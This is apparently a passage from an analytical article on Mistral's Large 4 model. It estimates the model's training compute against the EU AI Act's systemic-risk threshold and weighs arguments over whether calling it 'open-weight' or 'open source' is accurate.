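The Commission also accepts an estimate made by multiplying the number of GPUs by the training time, the peak speed of each GPU, and the share of that speed it actually achieved. Franzen put the training time at roughly two months, or 5.2 million seconds. Each GPU of this type can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If Mistral's 3,800 GPUs achieved 40% of this on average, training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. An average of 20% would have been enough to reach the threshold.

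The number of GPUs is in some doubt. Mistral gives it as 3,800, but Deutscher describes the 3,800 units as chips that each combine two GPUs with a processor. If Deutscher is right, the estimate doubles.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, adds little to the total. Deutscher reports that Large 4's attempts produced 33 billion tokens a day and that Mistral trained the model on just under half of them. The Commission counts the operations used to generate all of this text, including discarded attempts, as well as those used to train on it. Three weeks at this rate would add less than 2% of the threshold.

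The hardware estimate may be too high, because 2 × 10^25 operations would correspond to almost 70 trillion tokens, considerably more than developers usually report. The GPUs may have run less efficiently than assumed, or for less than the full two months. Large 4 is probably over the threshold, but perhaps not by much. Mistral knows the actual figures and has to estimate the total to within 30%.

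A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue at the same time that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones and so shouldn't count. Mistral would have a reasonable case on general ability, because Cornelißen lists Large 4 at 26 points on the Intelligence Index, against 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Its case is weaker on cybersecurity, where it advertised that the preview ranked among the world's top five models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

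If Large 4 counts as a model with systemic risk, Mistral must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft, although protecting the weights makes little sense when anyone can download them. Mistral would also lose the exemption under any license, so the hosting condition would not change its duties under the Act. The license affects those duties only if the model is under the threshold or Mistral persuades the Commission to make an exception.

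Large 3 could have the same problem. Its 3,000 GPUs were slower, and at 40% efficiency they would have needed a little over three months to reach 10^25 operations. Mistral didn't give the training time in its announcement.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the Act, called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI. As proposed, it left the open source exemption and the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The Commission can also adjust the threshold separately as technology develops.

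### Three positions on the word "open"

#### "Open-weight" is accurate and enough

The best argument for Mistral's preferred term, "open-weight", is that anyone can check whether a model's weights are available for download. Many customers also care most about this availability. Guillaume Lample's argument to Ortiz, that companies need a model nobody can withdraw, holds for a bank with its own servers even if the bank never learns what was in the training data. A term for models that give customers this protection is useful, and "open-weight" does the job without implying anything about the data or the rights of hosts.

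However, companies can't tell from the term "open-weight" what they may do with a model. The term covers both Mistral Large 2, whose license prohibited nearly all business use, and Mistral Large 3, whose license allowed any use. Mistral could fix this by always naming the license next to the term, as it does for most models in its catalog.

#### Any "open" label misleads

Besides objecting to the wrong use of "open source", Liesenfeld argues that releases like Mistral's draw attention away from projects that also share their data, such as the Swiss model Apertus. He concludes that "Europe does not need more open-weight models". On this view, a company that uses the word "open" benefits from the reputation of such projects without doing the same work.

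Mistral's own statements support this argument. When it introduced the Non-Production License in 2024, Mistral AI praised openness as a "safeguard for the transparency and accountability" that AI needs. Published weights alone provide little transparency or accountability. Someone who downloads Large 4 can test how it behaves but can't find out whose books or code Mistral trained it on.

Liesenfeld overstates one point when he writes that true performance evaluation is impossible without documented data. A model may have been trained on the answers to a public test, but evaluators can keep their tests private. Cognition did this with FrontierCode 2.0, a test of code quality. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 19.7% on it, the best score among the open-weight models Mistral compared, and Cornelißen adds that the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. Liesenfeld's other point, that outsiders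 can't test whether a developer complied with the law, is stronger, because private tests reveal little about where the training data came from.

#### Limits on hosts are a fair price for release

On the most favorable view of the license, Mistral can't afford to give its best model to competing hosts, so it must either release the model with a condition or not release it. The hosts then lose only an opportunity they wouldn't have had with a closed model either.

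This defense of the license doesn't justify any particular label for the model. Someone can believe that Mistral treats hosts fairly and still object to "OSS" in the release page's address, or consider the license unfair and still accept "open-weight".

#### Disagreements of fact and of words

Supporters of all three positions could agree that anyone can download Large 4, that most people and companies can use it for free, that hosts need permission to use it commercially, and that Mistral hasn't explained in detail what it trained the model on. If they still disagree about whether the model is "open", they disagree about what the word means, and more information about Large 4 wouldn't settle that. The word still matters because it affects who gets praise, public money and quick approval from legal departments.

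Other disagreements are factual, such as whether the word "open" misleads people. Deutscher's headline is some evidence that it does, since it reported the announcement of an open-weight model as news of an open-source one. A survey asking software buyers what they think they are allowed to do with an "open" or "open-weight" model would be better evidence.

Liesenfeld gives no figures to show whether releases like Large 4 take money or users away from projects such as Apertus. The models aren't close substitutes, since the largest version of Apertus in the index has 70 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as Large 4. A company that needs the strongest model it can run privately probably wouldn't have chosen Apertus anyway, but a government deciding which European project to fund might see the two as rivals.

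The argument that the condition is a fair trade-off depends most on whether Mistral would have released the weights of Large 4 without it. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 when it was a smaller company, which suggests that it could afford to do so again. But it has stopped publishing the weights of its current Codestral model, so it could plausibly have kept Large 4 closed too. Only Mistral knows what it would have chosen, and it has a reason to say that the condition was necessary.
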